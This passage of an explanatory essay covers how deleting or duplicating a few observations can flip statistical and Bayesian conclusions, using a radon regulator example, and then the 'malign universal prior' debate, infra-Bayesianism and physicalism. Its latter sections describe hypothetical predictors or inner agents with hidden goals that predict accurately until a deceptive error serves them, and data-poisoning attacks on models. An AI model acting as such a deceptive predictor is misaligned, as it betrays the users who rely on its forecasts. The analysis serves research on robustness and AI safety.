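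In a study of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, removing fewer than 1% of the observations reversed the sign of some estimated health effects. In the Mexican loan trial, removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. Other results held after the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

Large samples and small standard errors do not prevent this fragility. Suppose a million measurements follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero. But removing the highest 1% of the measurements lowers the mean by 0.027, making it negative. Collecting more data would shrink the standard error but not the effect of removing 1% of the measurements. Broderick and colleagues conclude that a result is fragile when it is small compared with the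 noise in individual observations, even if the model is exactly right. Simulations by Carreau and colleagues fit this explanation, since changing 10 of 100 observations hardly affected an estimated slope of 0.3 when there was little noise but reduced it to about 0.05 when there was a lot.

Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, extended the audit to Bayesian models, such as the radon model, whose posteriors have to be computed by random sampling. In a Bayesian analysis of the loan trial, they found that removing 0.36% of the observations, about 60, would make the loans appear clearly harmful. With 20 changes, Carreau and colleagues made the same trial appear to show a clear benefit.

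The audit is fast but not always accurate. For a study of drought and tree deaths with 87,390 observations, it took less than two minutes, while repeating the analysis took 12 hours. It predicted that removing 0.17% of the data would reverse the estimated link, but the reanalysis showed that 0.22% had to be removed. Nguyen and colleagues found that the method works well for simple regressions and less well for models that pool many groups, where it tended to exaggerate the change. It can also understate what an opponent could do, because the effect of removing one observation changes once others have been removed.

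*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the audit to gene data, points out that the approximation works best for small deletions and that analysts have little reason to worry about a result that changes only after a large one. Nguyen and colleagues likewise consider removing more than 1% of the data a large deletion. These views are reasonable if data go missing by accident, but the opponent in the soil study removed 13% on purpose.

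The timing of the audit matters too. Once the developer has deleted his seven homes, the regulator can audit only the other 912. She can learn from that what would happen if she lost more readings, but she needs to know what would happen if the missing ones were restored. The people who collect the data are in a better position to run the audit, because they can do it before anyone else can alter the data.

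### Priors that all assume complete data

A regulator who is unsure of her prior could follow the maxmin rule over a set of priors for the quantities in her model. Naveiro and colleagues do not test this, but a simple calculation suggests it would hardly help her. If she were estimating the average log radon level of all 919 homes and her prior counted for as much as one home, moving the centre of the prior by one unit would move her estimate by only 0.001. Deleting seven homes, each two units above the average, would lower the estimate by 0.015.

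Her set of priors would matter more for a county with few readings, whose predicted level depends partly on her prior for how much counties differ. But if the developer knew the set, he could compensate by deleting more homes. Each of his seven deletions lowered the expected cost by about $30, so if her most pessimistic prior put that cost $50 above her usual estimate, he would need to delete perhaps one or two more.

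Carreau and colleagues provide some evidence from 404 house prices. With the original data, estimates of the effect of an extra room range from 3.14 to 3.21 under three different priors. After an attack with 30 deletions and duplications, designed for the first prior, they range from 0.74 to 0.88. An agent who held all three priors would still be confident of an answer far too low. An opponent may not even need to know the agent's prior, since the attack designed for one prior also worked against the other two.

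A very firm prior offered more protection. When Carreau and colleagues replaced the third prior with one concentrated within about 0.1 of an effect of 3, the same attack lowered the estimate only to 1.59. However, this prior happened to be close to what the full data showed. An equally firm prior centered on a wrong value would have limited the influence of unaltered data just as strongly.

All these priors assume that nobody has removed any data, so the agent's model is misspecified whichever one she uses. More data would not correct her if the developer kept deleting from each new batch. Lanzani's rule, from the section on the taxpayer, makes an agent more cautious when her model fits badly. It would probably give her little warning here, because the remaining 912 readings are genuine and look slightly more regular than the full set.

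### Bayesian models of the attacker

A Bayesian regulator can drop the assumption of complete data by giving some probability to deletion. Suppose she thinks that if the developer has tampered with the survey, the full data would imply an expected health cost of $2,188. Writing p for her probability that he has, her expected cost after seeing the altered data is

$1,976 + p × $212,

which exceeds $2,000 when p is above 11%. A moderate suspicion is therefore enough to restore the original decision, although a developer who knew how suspicious she was could delete more homes.

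Researchers have begun to build models of this kind, but mostly for a different threat. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, consider an agent who learns from clean data and then predicts from inputs that an attacker may have altered. She assigns probabilities to the possible alterations and averages over what the original input could have been. Their method can also train a model against a range of possible attacks, and in their experiments this gave some protection against kinds of attack that the training had not included. Naveiro and colleagues describe extending such defences to altered training data as a natural next step.

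*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) proposes defending training data by discarding observations that are too far from a Bayesian model's predictions. This can remove false observations that somebody has added, but it can't restore real ones that have been deleted. Broderick and colleagues found that trimming extreme values did not necessarily make a study's conclusions less sensitive to missing data.

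### A set that allows for deleted homes

If the regulator can't put a probability on deletion, she can consider every way in which up to 1% of the survey might be missing. That allows for nine missing homes, so the possibilities she considers include the original data. Given those data, taking no action costs $2,188 on average, while the protective work costs $2,000 for certain. The maxmin rule therefore leads her to order the work, and the developer gains nothing from his seven deletions.

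She has to limit what the missing readings could have been, or a few imaginary homes with enormous radon levels would justify protective work everywhere. Suppose her limits let the missing homes change her estimate by at most $250 in either direction. The developer would then have to bring the expected cost below $1,750 to get his way. If further deletions had the same average effect as the first seven, he would need about 15 in total, or 1.6% of the data. Her set would then exclude the truth, but the margin would still have forced him to make about twice as many deletions.

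A contractor who sells the protective work can exploit the same margin. The regulator now orders the work whenever her estimate is above $1,750, so he profits from every home with an estimate between $1,750 and $2,000 without touching the data. He can also delete low readings to push more homes over the lower threshold. If her margin depends on how much tampering she thinks possible, he may be able to sell more work just by persuading her that tampering is common.

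Bewley's rule reverses these results if the status quo is to do nothing, because the regulator then orders the work only when her estimate is above $2,250. This protects her from the contractor, but the developer no longer has to delete anything in Lake County, because the full data give an estimate of only $2,188. If the work is the status quo and builders need an exemption to avoid it, Bewley's rule gives the same decisions here as the maxmin rule.

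The table compares her average loss per home in Lake County and three invented cases, judged by the full data. The Bayesian in the table assumes her data are complete.

| Case | Expected cost, full data | Expected cost, data she sees | Bayesian loses | Maxmin, up to 1% missing, loses | Bewley's rule, no work as status quo, loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer deletes seven homes | $2,188 | $1,976 | $188 | $0 | $188 |
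| Nobody deletes anything | $1,850 | $1,850 | $0 | $150 | $0 |
| Contractor deletes low readings | $1,600 | $1,800 | $0 | $400 | $0 |
| Contractor deletes low readings | $1,850 | $2,050 | $150 | $150 | $0 |

The regulator could reduce both kinds of loss if the surveyors kept a separate list of the homes they visited. If the list had 919 homes, she would know that seven were missing from her data and could ask for those readings. If the list matched her data, she could stop allowing for deletions, and the contractor could no longer exploit that margin. Duplicates are harder to rule out from the data alone because, as Carreau and colleagues note, real datasets often contain genuine ones.

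## Predictors that use the universal prior, and agents who know they do

The regulator's priors in the previous section all left out the possibility that someone had deleted data. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a far broader prior, which gives some probability to every pattern a computer program could produce. An agent who uses it has a misspecified model only if no program describes her data. But its definition is public, so a counterparty can reason about anyone who uses it. Some of the programs it covers would simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, and several writers argue that those inhabitants could manipulate her predictions. The argument is speculative, and nobody could compute the prior exactly.

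### Weighting programs by their length

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes the method as weighting hypotheses by their simplicity and then updating the weights by Bayes's rule. Each hypothesis is a program that prints a string of zeros and ones. A program that is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves its weight. The weight of a string x is

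M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summing over the programs p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next digit, the agent compares the weight of x followed by 0 with the weight of x followed by 1. Suppose she has seen 0101 and, for simplicity, only three programs fit.

| Program | Length | Relative weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 10 bits | 8 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then only ones | 12 bits | 2 | 1 |
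| Print 01011, then only zeros | 13 bits | 1 | 1 |

She gives the next digit an 8 in 11 chance of being 0, about 73%. If it is 0, she drops the other two programs. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. A translator of fixed length lets a program in one language run in another, which limits how much the priors' weights can differ. No computer can calculate the weights exactly, because there is no general way to tell which programs will never print another digit.

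The prior limits how many errors she can make. If some program n bits long prints her data, the prior gives at least 2⁻ⁿ to any stretch of the data, however long. That probability can't exceed the product of the probabilities she gave to each digit as it arrived, so she can give the true digit a probability of one half or less at most n times. (The firm that imitated a committed type relied on the same argument.) The limit doesn't restrict when those errors occur.

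### Programs with manipulators inside

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that this gap invites manipulation. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument, which has roughly five steps:

1. A short program can simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, might specify the rules, a suitable starting pattern and a cell to read digits from. The plausible range for such worlds is 10 to 1,000 bytes.
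2. Some of the inhabitants spread through their world and learn its laws. If the laws are simple, they can infer that a short program describes their world, and that what they do at easily specified places in it affects the universal prior.
3. They look for people in other worlds who use the prior to make important decisions, and concentrate on those whose programming language gives their own world a short description.
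4. At the easily specified places, they write out the digits that such a user has observed. Programs that read those places then fit her data and keep their weight.
5. When she faces an important decision, they write whatever continuation will lead her to do what they want.

No signal has to pass between the worlds, because an ideal predictor takes account of what every program prints. Xu illustrates this with a program that simulates our world and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could make that program print anything they liked by moving iron, although it is too long to have much weight in the prior.

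Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that is always correct, because nobody has to write the switch into the program. The program describes only a world, whose inhabitants decide to be accurate until a decision matters, like the false friend who told the truth while the stakes were small.

### Comparing the lengths

The manipulators can mislead the user only if their programs have enough weight compared with the honest one, which simulates our world and reads off her data. Let w be the number of bits needed to describe our world, and s the number needed to pick out her sensor and translate its physical state into digits. The honest program is then w + s bits long.

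The manipulators' program needs m bits to describe their world, the place to read from, and their decision to manipulate others. (If one such civilisation in 1,000 would do it, the decision costs about 10 bits.) The program also has to specify which target they imitate there. Suppose they choose targets at random according to the user's own prior, but consider only streams of data that inform an important decision by someone who uses it. If such streams have a share r of the prior's weight, Bayes's rule multiplies the probability of each by 1/r. Picking out her stream then costs them w + s − a bits, where a = log₂(1/r), and their whole program has a length of

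m + w + s − a.

The description of our world and her place in it cancels out of the comparison. The manipulators' program is shorter if a is greater than m, and its weight is 2^(a − m) times that of the honest program.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why *a* could be large. The universal prior isn't conditioned on anybody using it, so it gives weight to the possibility that the data come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. The manipulators can ignore stars and dust because they care only about decision-makers. Xu suggests that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits a given group of manipulators, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Considering only those worlds and decisions would save the manipulators 30 to 40 bits, and knowing that the user has the prior at all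 saves more.

Xu guesses that the facts about the user and her decision take at least a megabyte to describe, far more than the 10 to 1,000 bytes for the manipulators' world. But the saving can't exceed w + s, because the user's own stream is one of the important ones, and nobody knows how short the honest program could be.

Small differences in these quantities can reverse which program gets more weight. Suppose the honest program is 700 bits long and the manipulators save 150 bits. If m is 130, their program is 680 bits long and has about a million times the weight of the honest one, so the user is 99.9999% sure of whatever they want her to believe. If m is 160, their program is 710 bits long and the honest one has 1,024 times its weight. These values of m differ by only 30 bits, and no one can estimate m that precisely.

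Manipulation also reduces the manipulators' weight, because a program that makes a false prediction drops out as soon as the user sees the true digit. Suppose that at each important decision, programs with a tenth of the manipulators' remaining weight make the same false prediction. The user then gives that prediction a probability of at most 10%, and the manipulators lose a 20-bit lead after about 130 such decisions. Wyeth similarly argues that the user eventually learns she is not in the kind of simulation where somebody intervenes, though this could take many years.

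In a comment on Xu's post, John Wentworth argued that enough data should therefore remove the manipulators' influence altogether. The guarantee assumes that a program could produce the user's data, which may be false if the data depend on her own predictions, as when an opponent always does the opposite of what she predicts. Christiano replied that the manipulators need only a decision on which she gets feedback too late to recover, or never. The honest program always keeps some weight, so her prior is wrong rather than misspecified, but she may not have time to correct it.

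### Computing power, access and rivals

Finding users of the universal prior in other worlds would take a vast amount of computation. The prior doesn't depend on how long a program runs, but the program's inhabitants might have better uses for their computers. Xu replies that they need to do the computation only once and can influence many worlds, and that some worlds have far more computing power than others.

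The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The inhabitants of a program can influence the universal prior, but they can't exactly simulate anyone who uses it, because no program can compute it. They could simulate someone who uses an approximation, but a practical approximation has to favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole world before printing anything is extremely slow. The inhabitants would therefore have little influence on anyone who uses a practical approximation.

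A commenter answered that manipulators can predict a user without simulating her in full. An expert on a panel of ten can guess what will impress the government without building a copy of the government, and chess programs can play well while assuming that later moves will be random. But nostalgebraist doubts that small errors in such predictions have only small effects. In some physical problems, such as airflow over a wing, leaving out a very thin layer changes the answer completely. Neither side has produced a formal model that would settle the matter.

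Even if the manipulators know what message to write, they may not be able to write it where a program will read it. In the Game of Life, the simplest rule for reading output is to read one cell from the first step, long before anybody evolves to control it. Xu replies that the honest program also has to start reading at a late and awkward moment, and that a short description can specify a very large number, so a late start adds few bits. The manipulators can't observe where a program reads, but they can write the same message in many places.

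The user could make their task harder by choosing her programming language based on precise details of her world's history. They would then have to simulate that history exactly to know which version of the prior she will use. Xu suggests that this might remove much of their advantage, unless some worlds can simulate histories with little computation or their inhabitants can coordinate. The prosecutor who didn't know which judge would hear his case had a similar problem.

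Rival groups with different aims might also cancel out one another's influence. Xu thinks this unlikely, because a program's weight halves with each added bit of length. A group whose program is 10 bits shorter than its rival's has 1,024 times the weight, so one group may dominate any given decision. If 100 groups had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1%, or they could agree on a common aim.

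The manipulators may have a reason to leave the prior alone. If they use it themselves to work out which world they are in, others can manipulate them in the same way. In a reply to comments, nostalgebraist argued that such agents would all be better off if none of them manipulated the prior, and that agents who expect others to reason as they do would therefore abstain. Another participant agreed that this was possible, but thought that many powerful users of the prior might be too naive to reason that way and would still be worth manipulating.

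### Predictors that people could build

A practical predictor needs some limit on running time. One proposal, the speed prior, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-2 logarithms, a manipulator loses a 20-bit lead if its program takes about a million times as many steps as the honest one. Xu notes that very fast manipulators might still exist, and reports Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program can work by finding and running another program that is not chosen for speed.

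A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. The same guarantee then holds against any predictor within those limits. Others replied that a time limit would also exclude full simulations of our world, and that the best remaining program might be a predictor with its own goals, which could predict accurately until an error served those goals.

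In a review of Xu's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem extends well beyond Solomonoff's prior, and that the attack threatens any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, treats its hypotheses as predictions of its own observations, and can work out which civilisations are likely to exist and what they want.

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi reaches a similar conclusion without weighing any programs. In his example, humanity asks an honest AI oracle whether fighting an alien neighbour or giving up territory would make humanity's president happier in ten years. The oracle reasons that simulations of such moments probably outnumber real ones, and that most simulators have values closer to the aliens'. It therefore expects to see a happy president if humanity gives in, because the simulators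 would arrange this to influence real oracles.

As a remedy, Matolcsi proposes weighting each possibility by how much depends on the decision there. Suppose there are 999 simulations for every real case, but the real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one. The real case then counts for about 1,000 times as much as all the simulations together, so humanity should decide as if its own case were the real one. The oracle went wrong because people asked it for the probability of an observation when they needed expected values.

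The forum LessWrong lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 under the heading *Malign Prior Arguments*. Even writers who accept much of the argument doubt that it matters in practice. Wyeth, who had earlier rejected it, now finds no obvious logical flaw but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. Matolcsi expects that the argument won't matter in the medium term, and Christiano thinks it is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. According to Xu, Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks.

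### Promises and threats to a cautious user

A user who is unsure which programming language to trust could hold a set of universal priors, one for each language. Suppose one prior assigns the manipulators' hypothesis a probability of 99.9999% and another assigns it 0.1%. The manipulators want her to run a program that would lose her $100 million, so they predict that it will earn her $10 million. A Bayesian who held only the first prior would run it. Under the maxmin rule, she judges the program by the prior that gives it the lowest expected payoff. That is the second prior, under which she expects to lose almost $100 million, so she refuses.

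The manipulators do better with a threat. They predict that she will lose $1 billion unless she runs the program. In the worst case, refusing costs her almost $1 billion and running the program costs $100 million, so the maxmin user runs it. A Bayesian with the second version would refuse, because a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion costs only $1 million on average. A user who follows Bewley's rule, with refusing as the status quo, also refuses.

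| User | Response to the promise | Response to the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, manipulators at 99.9999% | runs the program | runs the program |
| Bayesian, manipulators at 0.1% | refuses | refuses |
| Maxmin, both versions | refuses | runs the program |
| Bewley's rule, refusing as status quo | refuses | refuses |

If the manipulators raise the threatened loss above $100 billion, even a 0.1% chance of it outweighs the cost of the program, and all four users give in. Bewley's rule therefore protects her only if there is a limit to what she believes she could lose.

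### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism, which combines the maxmin rule with a theory of learning. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. A 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP gives the example of a sequence whose odd-numbered digits the agent can't predict. A Bayesian who treats those digits as tosses of a fair coin has a misspecified model if only a third of them are ones. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include both distributions.

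Suppose the even-numbered digits are always 0, and one of her hypotheses is that they are, with no restriction on the odd-numbered ones. Once she has learned this, she can bet $1 at even odds that each even-numbered digit will be 0, and bet nothing on the rest. She wins $50 per 100 digits, even if an opponent chooses the odd-numbered digits to contradict her forecasts.

The theory's learning guarantees generalise this example. If one of her hypotheses contains the true distribution, and she can learn without making irreversible mistakes, then in the long run her average payoff is at least the worst-case payoff guaranteed under that hypothesis. Kosoy and Diffractor's update rule also takes into account what she would have received had the evidence been different, which keeps her to her original plan. She therefore avoids the sure loss that a maxmin agent suffered with the coin and the urn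 in the first section.

Those guarantees don't rule out the manipulators, who may need to influence only one irreversible decision. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy recommends infra-Bayesianism as a better framework for analysing the attack, but leaves the formal analysis for later. Her reason is that real agents can't simulate the worlds they reason about. If the agent favours simple hypotheses about her own observations, the manipulators can still gain by knowing whom they want to imitate.

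Kosoy's more specific remedy is another theory, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. A hypothesis about an agent's observations has to include a bridge rule, which specifies which physical events count as her observations. This rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. In the physicalist theory, hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations that take place in it, so they need no bridge rule. Kosoy says that the manipulators' hypotheses therefore lose their astronomical advantage in simplicity over the true one, though they aren't eliminated.

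The agent could then consult every hypothesis whose weight is within a factor of a billion of the leading one's, and refuse to act if they disagree. This works only if the true hypothesis is at most about 30 bits longer than the manipulators'. Christiano doubts that removing bridge rules is enough to make the gap that small. Kosoy replies by asking what the manipulators' hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one does not.

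Kosoy also suspects that two physicalist agents in the same world would come to agree, in which case a user and her AI system could not end up with different beliefs about whether they were in a simulation. Kosoy had not proved this or stated the theorem precisely. An ordinary agent might learn to reason as a physicalist by adopting a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent. Kosoy warns that this inner agent could have its own aims, which would make it a second source of manipulation.
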